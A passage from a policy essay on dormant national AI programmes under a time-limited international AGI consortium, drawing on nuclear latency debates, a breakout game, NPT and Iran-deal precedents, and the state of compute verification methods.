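During the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, and another drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to CBS News' *Iran says major U.S. tech firms are targets in the Middle East*. News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* describes this as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. It adds that researchers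 consider such buildings large and relatively fragile, and that they lack their own air defences.

The damage may have been lasting. Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026) cited a report that Amazon could not recover the sites, but Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an interest in that conclusion. Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) reports that on 30 November Rezaei again threatened American-linked data centres in the region if the United States resumed its strikes.

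Ordinary data centres therefore seem much easier to disable than Iran's enrichment plants, since drones could disable them, while Fordow required some of the heaviest bombs in the American arsenal. This comparison somewhat overstates how easy an attack would be, because the Amazon sites were commercial buildings above ground, whose designers had not expected a war. A state that feared attack could bury or disperse its machines, though it would still need to power and cool them, and dispersal would make very large training runs harder.

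Large data centres are also easy to find, but nothing visible from outside would show which one was training a forbidden model. An attacker would have to choose between destroying services that civilians depend on and waiting for better evidence, which might come after the training run had finished.

By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, it is worrying that attacks on the hardware would be easy and effective while the target's intentions would be hard to verify. States might then avoid restarting their programmes, but any attacks that still happened would be more likely to hit innocent states. Owners of large data centres would have good reason to want inspections, if only to show that they were not worth attacking.

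### What would survive an attack

After two rounds of strikes, Iran still had its uranium stock, at least several hundred advanced centrifuges, enrichment infrastructure, and trained staff with their know-how, according to Zimmt. Israel had killed some of the scientists, but knowledge remained spread across a programme that had run for decades.

A dormant AI programme could keep even more after an attack. Customers of the damaged Amazon sites were advised to move their work to other regions, and a government could similarly store copies of its model weights abroad. Developers also save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a prepared team attacked mid-run would lose only the work done since the last copy. The engineers would be harder to replace, but any consortium would find it difficult to justify killing civilians for work that was lawful until a few weeks earlier.

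An attack would mainly delay the programme until the state found new machines, and the earlier breakout formula shows how short that delay might be. In the example without efficiency gains, destroying half of the 100,000 chips would double the training time from 145 days to 290. If training efficiency had tripled every year for three years, the same attack would lengthen the run only from about 5 days to 11. Even if the attack destroyed 90 per cent of the chips in that case, the state could still finish in under two months. Attacks on hardware would therefore be less useful just when a dormant programme was most threatening.

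The attacker would also lose information. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by November 2026 its inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power station in recent months. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. A government would have little reason to admit a consortium's inspectors if it thought they were choosing targets, and even less if it had already been bombed.

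### Who would carry out an attack

The two main consortium designs rely on economic penalties, such as withholding chips or ending AI-related trade. A consortium could also remotely shut down machines that it or its members controlled, which would be quicker than sanctions and less dangerous than bombing. It would have to depend on a member's armed forces for a physical attack.

The IAEA has the same limitation. Its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, but by then two members of the agency had already decided on their own to go to war over the programme. The Security Council would be an awkward route for AI as well, since the United States and China both hold vetoes and both would probably have dormant programmes. In Forethought's design, four founders could block an attack if it counted as a major decision. The United States could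 still act alone, and other states might then see the consortium as a cover for American policy.

A member's willingness to attack would also vary over time. Israel's considerations in October 2024 and June 2025 were similar in many ways, but the United States advised against striking nuclear sites in 2024 and, under a new president, supported it in 2025. A hedging state could not know whether it would face a cautious government, and might restart its programme when it expected one.

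The threat of attack would be weakest against the states with the most advanced dormant programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, but if Chinese or American companies stood down under a consortium, their dormant programmes would be in nuclear-armed states, and bombing their data centres could start a nuclear war. The states a consortium could attack at tolerable risk would mostly be middle powers without nuclear weapons, which would also need the longest to catch up.

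## Races between dormant programmes as the exclusive period ends

If several states kept dormant AI programmes, each would have to watch the others as well as the consortium. A government that expected its rivals to restart on the day the exclusive period ended might want to restart first. Nuclear strategists have argued for decades about a similar situation, in which every nuclear power has dismantled its weapons but can rebuild them.

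### Whether the ability to rearm would keep the peace

In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the first serious American plan for controlling atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. No international guard could have stopped a government from seizing the plants on its soil. As Ford (2010) describes in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, the report therefore recommended spreading the plants among the main powers. A government that seized the plants on its territory would gain little, because the others could seize theirs. The United Nations never adopted the plan that grew out of the report.

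Jonathan Schell used similar reasoning in *The Abolition* (1984), which proposed that nuclear powers disarm but stay ready to rearm. Any state that broke the ban would prompt others to rearm too, and would end up in another balance of terror. In Schell's words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Michael Mazarr's 1997 version, virtual nuclear arsenals, went less far. States would keep warheads, missiles and guidance sets separate, and could assemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

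In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Thomas Schelling (2009) argued that a world where governments had given up nuclear weapons but could rebuild them would be more dangerous than one with some nuclear weapons. He thought that if a major war broke out or seemed likely, each government would have to assume that the others were rebuilding, and so would rebuild as fast as it could. The first to finish might attack its enemies' laboratories and stocks of material, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in. Governments would therefore keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of targets even in peacetime. Schelling pointed out that nobody had nuclear weapons when war began in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before it ended.

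Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, believed that nuclear weapons had kept the peace among the major powers since 1945. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he expected sensible governments to cheat on a ban because others might, and predicted a "mad scramble to rearm" once any state thought its existence was threatened. In an earlier essay, which Ford quotes, he argued that only the products of factories can deter, not the factories themselves. He also worried that an aggressor could seize a city before its victim had rebuilt any weapons. The victim would then have to threaten nuclear war to get the city back, and the aggressor might not believe the threat. The strategist Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor", according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*.

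Critics often compare a rearmament race with the summer of 1914. Germany's war plan depended on reaching its main objectives before Russia had finished mobilising, so a decision to mobilise was practically a decision to fight. Mazarr replied that governments would be very unlikely to adopt a doctrine of firing weapons as they reassembled them. Ford was not much reassured, because the winner of the race would have a strong reason to strike if it could stop the loser from ever rearming, whatever its published doctrine.

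Bruce Blair, an advocate of taking nuclear forces off alert, replied instead that some weapons would already be ready by the later stages of a race, and that these would keep the situation stable while states prepared the rest. Ford thought this conceded too much, because it implied that ready weapons were safer than the dismantled ones Blair wanted.

Both sides agreed that much depends on whether a state's means of rearming could survive an attack. If so, the first state to rearm would gain little by striking. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggested burying the facilities deep underground. Ford objected that a state would have to protect its factories, warhead stores, missiles and communications, and that an enemy could halt rearmament by disabling any essential part.

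Schelling thought a better outcome was possible, in which former nuclear powers deterred one another by making it known that they would respond promptly to any rearmament. In a crisis, they might agree to build small, inspected arsenals together. Schell doubted that technical limits would hold for long. In The Nation's *Reaching Zero*, he cited a State Department estimate that the bomb was available to some fifty countries besides Japan, and said that only a political decision could explain why a country did not build it.

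Nobody can settle the argument from experience, since no group of nuclear powers has ever disarmed together. Schelling's case is most convincing once a war has started, because a government facing defeat has little to lose by rearming. It is weaker in peacetime, when the same government would be giving up a fairly safe position for an uncertain lead.

### A game with two dormant programmes

A simple game shows how both sides could be right. Two states have dormant AI programmes, and each must choose to stay dormant or break out. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state making the choice. The numbers are invented for illustration.

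| The state's choice | If its rival stays dormant | If its rival breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| Stay dormant | 3 | 0 |
| Break out | 4 if nobody stops it, −2 if somebody does | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the consortium or its members stop a state that breaks out alone. If a state's rival stays dormant, breaking out is worth 4 − 6p on average and staying dormant is worth 3, so the state does better by breaking out only if p is below 1/6. If the state expects its rival to break out, following is worth 1 and staying dormant is worth 0, so it does better by following.

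If p is below 1/6, both states break out whatever they expect of each other, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3. If p is above 1/6, it is stable for both states to stay dormant or for both to break out, because in either case neither gains by switching alone. Schell describes the outcome where both stay dormant, and Schelling the one where both break out.

The outcome then depends on what each state expects its rival to do. The next table shows how likely a rival's breakout must seem before a state does better by breaking out itself.

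| Chance of stopping a lone breakout (p) | Breakout pays if the rival's breakout seems more likely than |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 83 per cent |

Suppose that in a quiet year each government sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will restart. Both stay dormant even if p is only 20 per cent. If a military crisis raises each government's estimate of the other restarting to 50 per cent, both restart when p is 25 per cent but stay dormant when p is 50 per cent. This is roughly Schelling's worry about war, but here good enforcement could also keep a crisis from turning into a race.

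Misunderstanding could have the same effect as a crisis. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one state considers reasonable hedging may look like aggression to another. Soldiers, intelligence analysts and scientists within the same government may also interpret the same evidence differently. A new data centre could therefore make a rival government think a restart is more likely, even if nobody intended one.

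In the first table, a state that waits gets nothing, even if the consortium stops its rival. That may be too pessimistic. If stopping the rival put the waiting state back where it was, waiting would be worth 3p, and better than following whenever p was above 1/3. Mutual breakout would then no longer be stable. A consortium might therefore prevent a race more effectively by convincing each member that it would quickly stop the others than by threatening to punish that member.

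Schell expected other states to rearm before the first one could benefit from its lead. Suppose nobody stops a state that breaks out alone, but its rival has a chance r of catching up in time, which would leave both with a payoff of 1. The expected payoff from breakout is then 4 − 3r, which is better than holding back only if r is below 1/3. Two states that could each restart quickly might therefore deter each other even without a consortium.

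For AI, r depends on how long a lead would last. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no state can be confident of winning, because new methods keep proving forecasts wrong and a technical advantage may not translate into a military one. If a government thought its rival had an even chance of catching up, a lone breakout would be worth only 2.5 and the government would stay dormant. But if AI systems could greatly speed up AI research, an early lead might keep growing and r would be small. The essay also warns that a state which believes it is losing might react drastically, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Uncertainty about who is ahead may therefore prevent some races while it lasts.

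The value of mutual breakout is also in doubt. Ford points out that other states' ability to rearm deters a state only if it wants nuclear weapons to counter theirs. A weak state that fears a neighbour's conventional army might accept a world of nuclear powers in order to have its own bomb. This problem is likely to be bigger for AGI, which a government might want for economic growth or medicine regardless of what its rivals did. If both governments valued mutual breakout at more than 3, they would have no common interest in staying dormant.

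On the other hand, a government that expected two hurried AGI projects to end in disaster might value mutual breakout at −5. It would then do better to stay dormant even if it were certain its rival would restart. That would remove the race, but it would also give a reckless rival a reason to go first. In the nuclear debate, nearly everyone assumed a state would want to match its opponent's weapons. Governments might disagree much more about whether to match an opponent's AGI project.

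### Small violations and hidden programmes

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought that a country able to mobilise its arms industry quickly would be safer in accepting arms control, since it could make cheating unprofitable. But he wanted the remaining arsenals to be fairly large, because a few hidden bombs could be decisive if everyone else had none but would matter little to powers with hundreds.

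Kahn's point implies that a consortium would protect itself better against cheating by continuing to improve its AI systems than by pausing, because a secret project would find it harder to catch up. But this progress would also give the members more reason to fear the consortium.

Schell wanted disarmed states to have strong defences against the small, untested force that a cheat could build in secret. Other analysts worried that a cheat with good defences could withstand the small arsenals its opponents managed to rebuild. An AI consortium could use its systems to find and repair weaknesses in all its members' networks, which would reduce the 4 that a lone breaker hoped to gain. But if it protected some members much better than others, the better-protected members might feel freer to break out.

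Ford also discusses what Brad Roberts, an expert on nuclear policy, called "wildfire" proliferation. As more countries learned to build weapons quickly, one restart could set off many. Peter Wilson, another analyst, wondered whether an American president would dare to restart production if that would spread nuclear weapons around the world. If there were twenty dormant AI programmes instead of two, each government would have to estimate the chance that at least one of the other nineteen would restart. If each of the nineteen had a 3 per cent chance of restarting, independently of the rest, that chance would be about 44 per cent.

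### The last nine months

Now suppose the exclusive period ends on a known date. The consortium needs three months to detect a forbidden restart and another six to respond. A state that restarts with less than nine months left will be acting lawfully before the response is ready. Unless others are willing to punish it after the ban has ended, p falls to zero. Breakout is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states restart and each gets a payoff of 1.

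Enforcement might weaken even earlier. David Kay, who led weapons inspections in Iraq, argued that governments tend to overlook violations when admitting them would force hard choices. In Ford's summary, Kay's examples include the Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. With a year left on an AI treaty, a government might well decide that an ambiguous reading from a data centre did not justify a confrontation over a rule that would soon expire.

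A state that restarted its programme two years before the exclusive period ended could still be stopped, so the race to break out would not necessarily extend back through the whole period. Lawful preparation would, because a state that expected a race would want to begin it with as many chips and engineers as possible, and it could acquire both without breaking any rule.

In the earlier example without efficiency gains, two states with 20,000 chips each would both need about two years to repeat the largest training run of 2025. If one state's cloud companies bought another 80,000 chips before the exclusive period ended, that state could finish in 145 days and lead by about 19 months. Its rival would probably notice the purchases and match them, leaving neither state with a lead after both had spent a great deal of money. But each could then finish a run in under five months, which is less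 time than the consortium needs to detect and stop it. The lawful build-up would therefore undermine enforcement for the rest of the exclusive period, not just for its last nine months.

Waltz foresaw something similar for virtual nuclear arsenals, whose owners would constantly worry about falling behind in the speed of production. Schelling wrote in 1976 that what matters about a state "having the bomb" is what it could build. By 2009 he wanted this set out as a schedule of how many weapons a government could mobilise and by when. A consortium could keep a similar schedule for each dormant programme. If the estimated times all began to shorten a few years before the exclusive period ended, that would be a better warning of a race than any single purchase.

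Several things could weaken the incentive to race. Chip suppliers could agree beforehand to cut off any state that restarted early, even if the cut-off came after the treaty ended. The states could negotiate a successor agreement while p was still high. An uncertain end date would make the last nine months harder to identify, but it would make every rumour of the end more dangerous. The MAGIC proposal contains no end date, so a race could start whenever enough governments believed the monopoly was about to collapse.

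Nuclear strategists assumed that nobody would have a bomb when the race started. When an exclusive period ends, however, the consortium might already have AGI, since Forethought's deadline could fall up to five years after AGI is developed. The quickest way for a state to catch up would then be to take over the consortium's machines, staff or model weights rather than restart its own programme.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report's reasoning about seizure applies here. Under Forethought's plan, if Washington seized the consortium's machines on its soil, the other founding states could seize those on theirs, though each would have far fewer. China would host none of the machines and would have to rely on its own dormant programme. Dividing the encrypted model weights among the founders, as Forethought proposes, would help, but staff could still go home and restart their own countries' programmes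 with the consortium's methods.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years

Two time-limited nuclear agreements offer some evidence about what states do as an end date approaches, though no AGI monopoly has ever ended.

The United States and the Soviet Union proposed in their matching drafts of August 1967 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty last indefinitely. Some of the states that would have to forgo nuclear weapons, notably Italy and West Germany, objected because they could not foresee how the treaty would affect their security and their nuclear industries. Under the compromise in Article X, a conference would meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force, and a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

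There is little sign that states expanded their lawful nuclear capacity because the conference was due in 1995, as they should have done if the game were a good guide to this case. Japan started building Rokkasho in 1993, but it had planned the plant for years as part of its energy policy. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but its dispute was about inspections. Meanwhile, South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its bombs, and France and China joined in 1992.

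Japan's conduct suggests that a hedging state may value a treaty with an end date. In the summer of 1993 its government hesitated to commit to extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, which led to speculation abroad that it wanted to preserve a nuclear option. A new prime minister, Morihiro Hosokawa, endorsed the indefinite extension that August.

At the 1995 conference in New York, the nuclear powers and their allies pressed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred a series of 25-year terms, so they could demand progress on disarmament before each renewal. Canada gathered support for indefinite extension from more than a hundred states, enough to win a vote. But a narrow or bitter vote could have damaged the treaty, so the conference president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, worked for a decision that nobody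 would formally oppose.

South Africa helped by proposing principles for disarmament and a stronger process for reviewing how well states kept their promises. The final package included a commitment to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Arab states obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

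The states without nuclear weapons had given up their deadline in return for promises that were only partly kept. Negotiators completed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no zone free of nuclear weapons. This resembles the problem that Spaniel identified in bargains over nuclear restraint, in which a state receives less once it has given up the option that led others to make concessions. Members of an AGI consortium who were willing to extend its monopoly could protect themselves by insisting on some of their rewards before the vote.

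The 1995 deadline probably caused no race because it did not threaten to end the treaty. Article X let the conference choose how long to extend the treaty, but did not list immediate expiry as an option. A state that wanted to leave could also withdraw on three months' notice without waiting for the conference. The case is therefore evidence about deadlines for a decision, which are much less dangerous than dates on which a ban lapses.

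Forethought's draft is closer to this arrangement than to a fixed expiry, because it does not provide for the monopoly to lapse at the deadline. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could block any decision that needed two-thirds, so much would depend on what happened if the members failed to agree. By refusing to agree, the United States could prolong the monopoly if the old rules stayed in force until members agreed on new ones, or end it if the old rules lapsed. Other members would have good reason to maintain their dormant programmes in either case, but a lapse would give them a date to prepare for.

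### The Iran deal's expiry dates

The 2015 Iran deal resembles the game more closely, because some of its most important limits were temporary and were due to end in stages.

| Restriction | Planned end |
|---|---|
| UN restrictions on arms sales | October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on missile activity | October 2023 |
| Special procedure for restoring UN sanctions | October 2025 |
| Main limits on the number of centrifuges | January 2026 |
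| Enrichment no higher than 3.67 per cent, and a 300-kilogram limit on the uranium stock | January 2031 |
| Extra monitoring of centrifuge production | January 2036 |
| Extra monitoring of uranium ore | January 2041 |

Critics predicted that Iran's breakout time would shrink as these limits ended, even if Iran obeyed every rule. President Obama partly agreed, saying in an April 2015 radio interview that advanced centrifuges might reduce it almost to zero after 13 to 15 years. Supporters answered that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections would still bind Iran, and that a delay of ten years or more was better than none.

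The negotiators allowed some preparation for the period after the limits. From the eighth year, Iran could make up to 200 a year of each of two advanced centrifuge models, as long as it left out the rotors, the fast-spinning parts that do the enriching. The game predicts this kind of lawful build-up before an end date, but here the deal set the pace. Without such a schedule, each side would have had to guess how much preparation the other would accept.

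The prediction was never properly tested, because the deal broke down long before most of its limits were due to end. Only the first two dates in the table passed as planned. Iran's breakout time did shrink, but this happened because Iran stopped observing the limits, not because they expired. That does not confirm the critics' prediction, though supporters still cannot show that a longer-lasting deal would have avoided the same problem in 2031.

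One of the dates does seem to have affected behaviour, though mainly that of the states enforcing the deal. The special procedure let a participant restore UN sanctions without a Security Council veto. Britain, France and Germany started it on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, about three weeks before the procedure would have expired. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The European governments also had other reasons to act, since Iran had exceeded the limits for years and had restricted inspections after the June war. But they would have lost their strongest lawful penalty if they had waited until November.

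The game assumes that the risk of being stopped falls as the end date approaches. The European decision suggests that the risk may rise first, because governments may prefer to use a penalty while they still have it. In the nine-month example, the most dangerous time for a state with a suspicious AI programme might therefore be about a year before the end date. If the state expected to be punished then anyway, it might restart the programme even earlier.

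## How an agreement can limit dormant capacity

A treaty can make restarting a dormant programme easier to notice, slower or less attractive, but it cannot remove engineers' knowledge of how to enrich uranium or train a model. Governments have tried all three approaches with nuclear technology.

### What nuclear agreements do to latency

Safeguards leave a state's capacity in place but make it harder to use in secret. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the IAEA's methods one by one as a possible guide for AI. States declare their material, inspectors measure it, and seals and cameras monitor it between visits. The agency traditionally aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month.

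Inspectors originally concentrated on declared sites, and before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they visited. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it report more of their activities, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit at short notice and take swabs for traces of undeclared work. Japan has accepted the protocol, which does not reduce its capacity to build nuclear weapons but would make it hard to begin a weapons programme unnoticed.

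Exporting governments lengthen breakout time by refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology, which most countries need years to develop alone. The United Arab Emirates went further in a 2009 agreement with the United States by promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Few other countries have made this promise, because it means giving up a right that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left them and that Japan and the Netherlands still use.

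Fuel banks and multinational enrichment plants weaken the civilian case for a national enrichment plant. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that member states can buy from if their normal supply fails for political reasons. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium through a joint company, Urenco.

Joint ventures have also gone wrong. Iran bought into Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in the 1970s but received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home. A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme.

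An alliance guarantee, such as the American promise to defend Japan, is meant to reduce a state's motive to build nuclear weapons, but it leaves the capacity to build them intact. If the state stopped believing in the guarantee, it would still have whatever plants and engineers it had acquired by then.

### The international authority proposed in 1946

The 1946 plan was more ambitious than any of these. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that a ban enforced by inspectors held "no promise of adequate security". Only its proposed Atomic Development Authority would be allowed to carry out dangerous activities, including all research on explosives, much as only MAGIC would be allowed to train advanced AI. States could carry out other activities, including running safer types of power reactor, under licence and with little inspection.

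*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also proposed that the authority own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. This would have made inspection much simpler, because any national uranium mine would have been a violation, whatever the uranium was for.

The plan spread the authority's plants among countries so that no government would gain much by seizing those on its soil, but it also relied on warning. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* stressed danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid", and estimated that a state would need at least a year after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war. The authority would keep stockpiles small and, where it could, "denature" the material to make it harder to use in a bomb. Scientists soon had to issue a statement correcting public misunderstanding of how much safety denaturing could provide.

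A seizure of an AI consortium's data centre would be just as visible, but it would not give the other members a year to respond, because a government that seized working machines with a finished model on them could use the model the same day. Forethought's draft includes kill switches and divided model weights to guard against an American takeover of the data centres. These safeguards would have to provide the delay that physics provided in 1946.

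President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. It was already working on its own bomb, did not want foreign inspectors on its territory, and expected the United States to command a majority in any body without a veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

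The order of steps in the Baruch Plan was at least as serious a problem as Baruch's demand about the veto, which often gets the blame for the plan's failure. That order was already in the original plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, they would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Soviet leaders could see this too, which gave them a reason to refuse, though Stalin might have refused any version. An AI consortium that left one member ahead for the first several years would give the others a similar reason to stay out, or to join and keep a dormant programme.

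### The AI counterparts

The table pairs each nuclear instrument with the closest AI measure. The pairing is partly inference, because most AI proposals aim to stop dangerous development and do not discuss latency.

| Nuclear instrument | Effect on latency | AI counterpart | Main gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and the Additional Protocol | Makes secret use harder | Chip registry, declared data centres, monitoring hardware | Monitoring hardware is at the design or laboratory stage |
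| Limits on enrichment and reprocessing | Lengthens breakout | Cap on chips outside monitored sites, export controls | Small hidden clusters are hard to find |
| Fuel bank | Removes a reason for a national programme | Guaranteed access to the consortium's models | The consortium could cut off access |
| Multinational plant | Replaces a national programme with a shared one | Shared data centres, seconded researchers | Staff can take methods home |
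| Alliance guarantee | Removes the motive | Promise of protection from AI attack | The consortium's own members are the likeliest threat |

The strictest limits come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would stop everybody from developing superintelligence, potentially for decades, and does not include a consortium. One possible condition for lifting the restrictions is the creation of a globally monitored development project, so the agreement could come before a consortium.

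The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit that MAGIC suggested for 2023, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Coalition members would trace existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

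On the assumptions of the earlier breakout formula, 16 chips would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in five years. They would need about 2,500 years to repeat the largest training run of 2025. The cap would therefore greatly limit latency if training methods did not improve. But if training efficiency tripled every year for three years, the same chips could match DeepSeek-R1 in roughly nine months. Scher and colleagues estimate that training this Chinese model took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

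For this reason they would also restrict research into better training methods, which goes beyond anything in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also examine the permitted medium-sized runs, where an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The ban would limit the part of a dormant programme that chip counts miss, but it would also be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, since researchers can come up with ideas without using a data centre.

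Access to the consortium's models would work like nuclear fuel from abroad, because a state could use the product without learning to make it. The access Forethought proposes for countries in good standing is more like a supply contract than a fuel bank, since the supplier can end it at any time. A closer equivalent to a fuel bank would be copies of the model running under inspection in several countries, with an agreement that no single member could switch them off. The Eurodif case suggests that a state that doubts its supply will want its own programme, whatever share it holds in the joint one.

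Secondment would send a country's best researchers to work for the consortium. None of the recent proposals seems to use it as a limit on latency, and the nearest precedent is the 1946 plan to recruit the authority's staff from many nations. A restart at home would be slower while the researchers were away, but once they returned with the consortium's latest methods, it would be faster than if they had never left. Long contracts and a gap before anyone could take up related work at home would reduce this risk, although Khan learned what he needed in only a few years at a subcontractor.

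### What is technically ready

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of verification into two halves. Inspectors must check that declared computing matches what its owners say, and must establish that nobody is doing undeclared computing, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The paper describes six sources of evidence that could each support a full check:

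- security features built into AI chips
- devices that tap the network between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three could start soon, but their value depends on how loyal the staff are to a cheating government and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress on them. Their working paper is based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, so even its favourable judgements have yet to be tested in a real data centre.

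Ordinary inspection is the method most ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres, chip factories and storage sites as "currently deployable", but notes that they are labour-intensive and do not provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which add destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. *Article VII*, a version of MIRI's chip-monitoring rules on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines resident inspectors with tamper-proof cameras, power and heat measurements, and reruns of declared work at the inspectorate's own facility.

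Much of the equipment for continuous monitoring is still experimental. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checks, but offers only a schematic design. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to a single Nvidia H200 chip, whereas a data centre can hold tens of thousands. Location checks may arrive sooner. The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law described in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, would require them in advanced American-made AI chips to prevent smuggling. A chip's location does not reveal what it is computing, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as separate things to verify.

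Forecasts of when the rest will be ready depend on effort. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, checks on data centres are possible within a few years if governments work seriously towards them. Governments would need to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to analyse the results without revealing secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) was also fairly optimistic, arguing that most foreseeable problems would resemble ones that nuclear arms control had solved. But it assumed that chips would have verification features built in, such as a log that shows signs of tampering. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

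Hidden sites will become harder to find as chips improve, because they will need less power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, based on the maker's figures for complete servers, and that performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing power would need about 12 megawatts after five years. Roughly 500 data centres worldwide already draw more than 10 megawatts, and a naval reactor could power a site without the public grid.

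The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for thousands of chips running for months. A cluster just above MIRI's cap would use little more than 20 kilowatts, about as much as a couple of electric car chargers, and no inspectorate could find every cluster that small. The cap would work more like the 1946 rule on uranium, under which any unauthorised operation that was discovered counted as a violation.

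### Seeing capacity but not intention

Nuclear inspectors cannot observe a government's intentions directly, but they can sometimes infer them from physical measurements, such as those that detect highly enriched uranium. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can independently check such measurements against objective standards, but have no comparable method for determining in advance what harm an AI system might do. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. MIRI adds that tests of AI capabilities lag behind the capabilities themselves, though a slowdown might let the tests catch up.

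Most agreements would therefore limit training compute, which is only a proxy for danger and is itself hard to observe. Scher and colleagues would begin by checking whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. The two are becoming harder to tell apart because developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the successful ones. Much of that work looks like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that if a dangerous model already exists, inspectors would have to control running models as well as training them, which would be more intrusive. This problem would arise with a former leader that kept its model weights.

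It is also uncertain which hardware an agreement should cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to violate one. It sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems as well. A rule covering more hardware would catch more cheating but affect far more legitimate users. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify this as a general dilemma of arms control, because states want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

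An agreement could avoid some arguments about a government's intentions by restricting specific preparations. It might require members to report any plan to connect chips into a larger cluster, and bar them from keeping a team solely to rehearse very large training runs. A breach would not prove that a government had decided to restart its AI programme, but other members could respond to the breach itself.

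### Inspection that reveals too much

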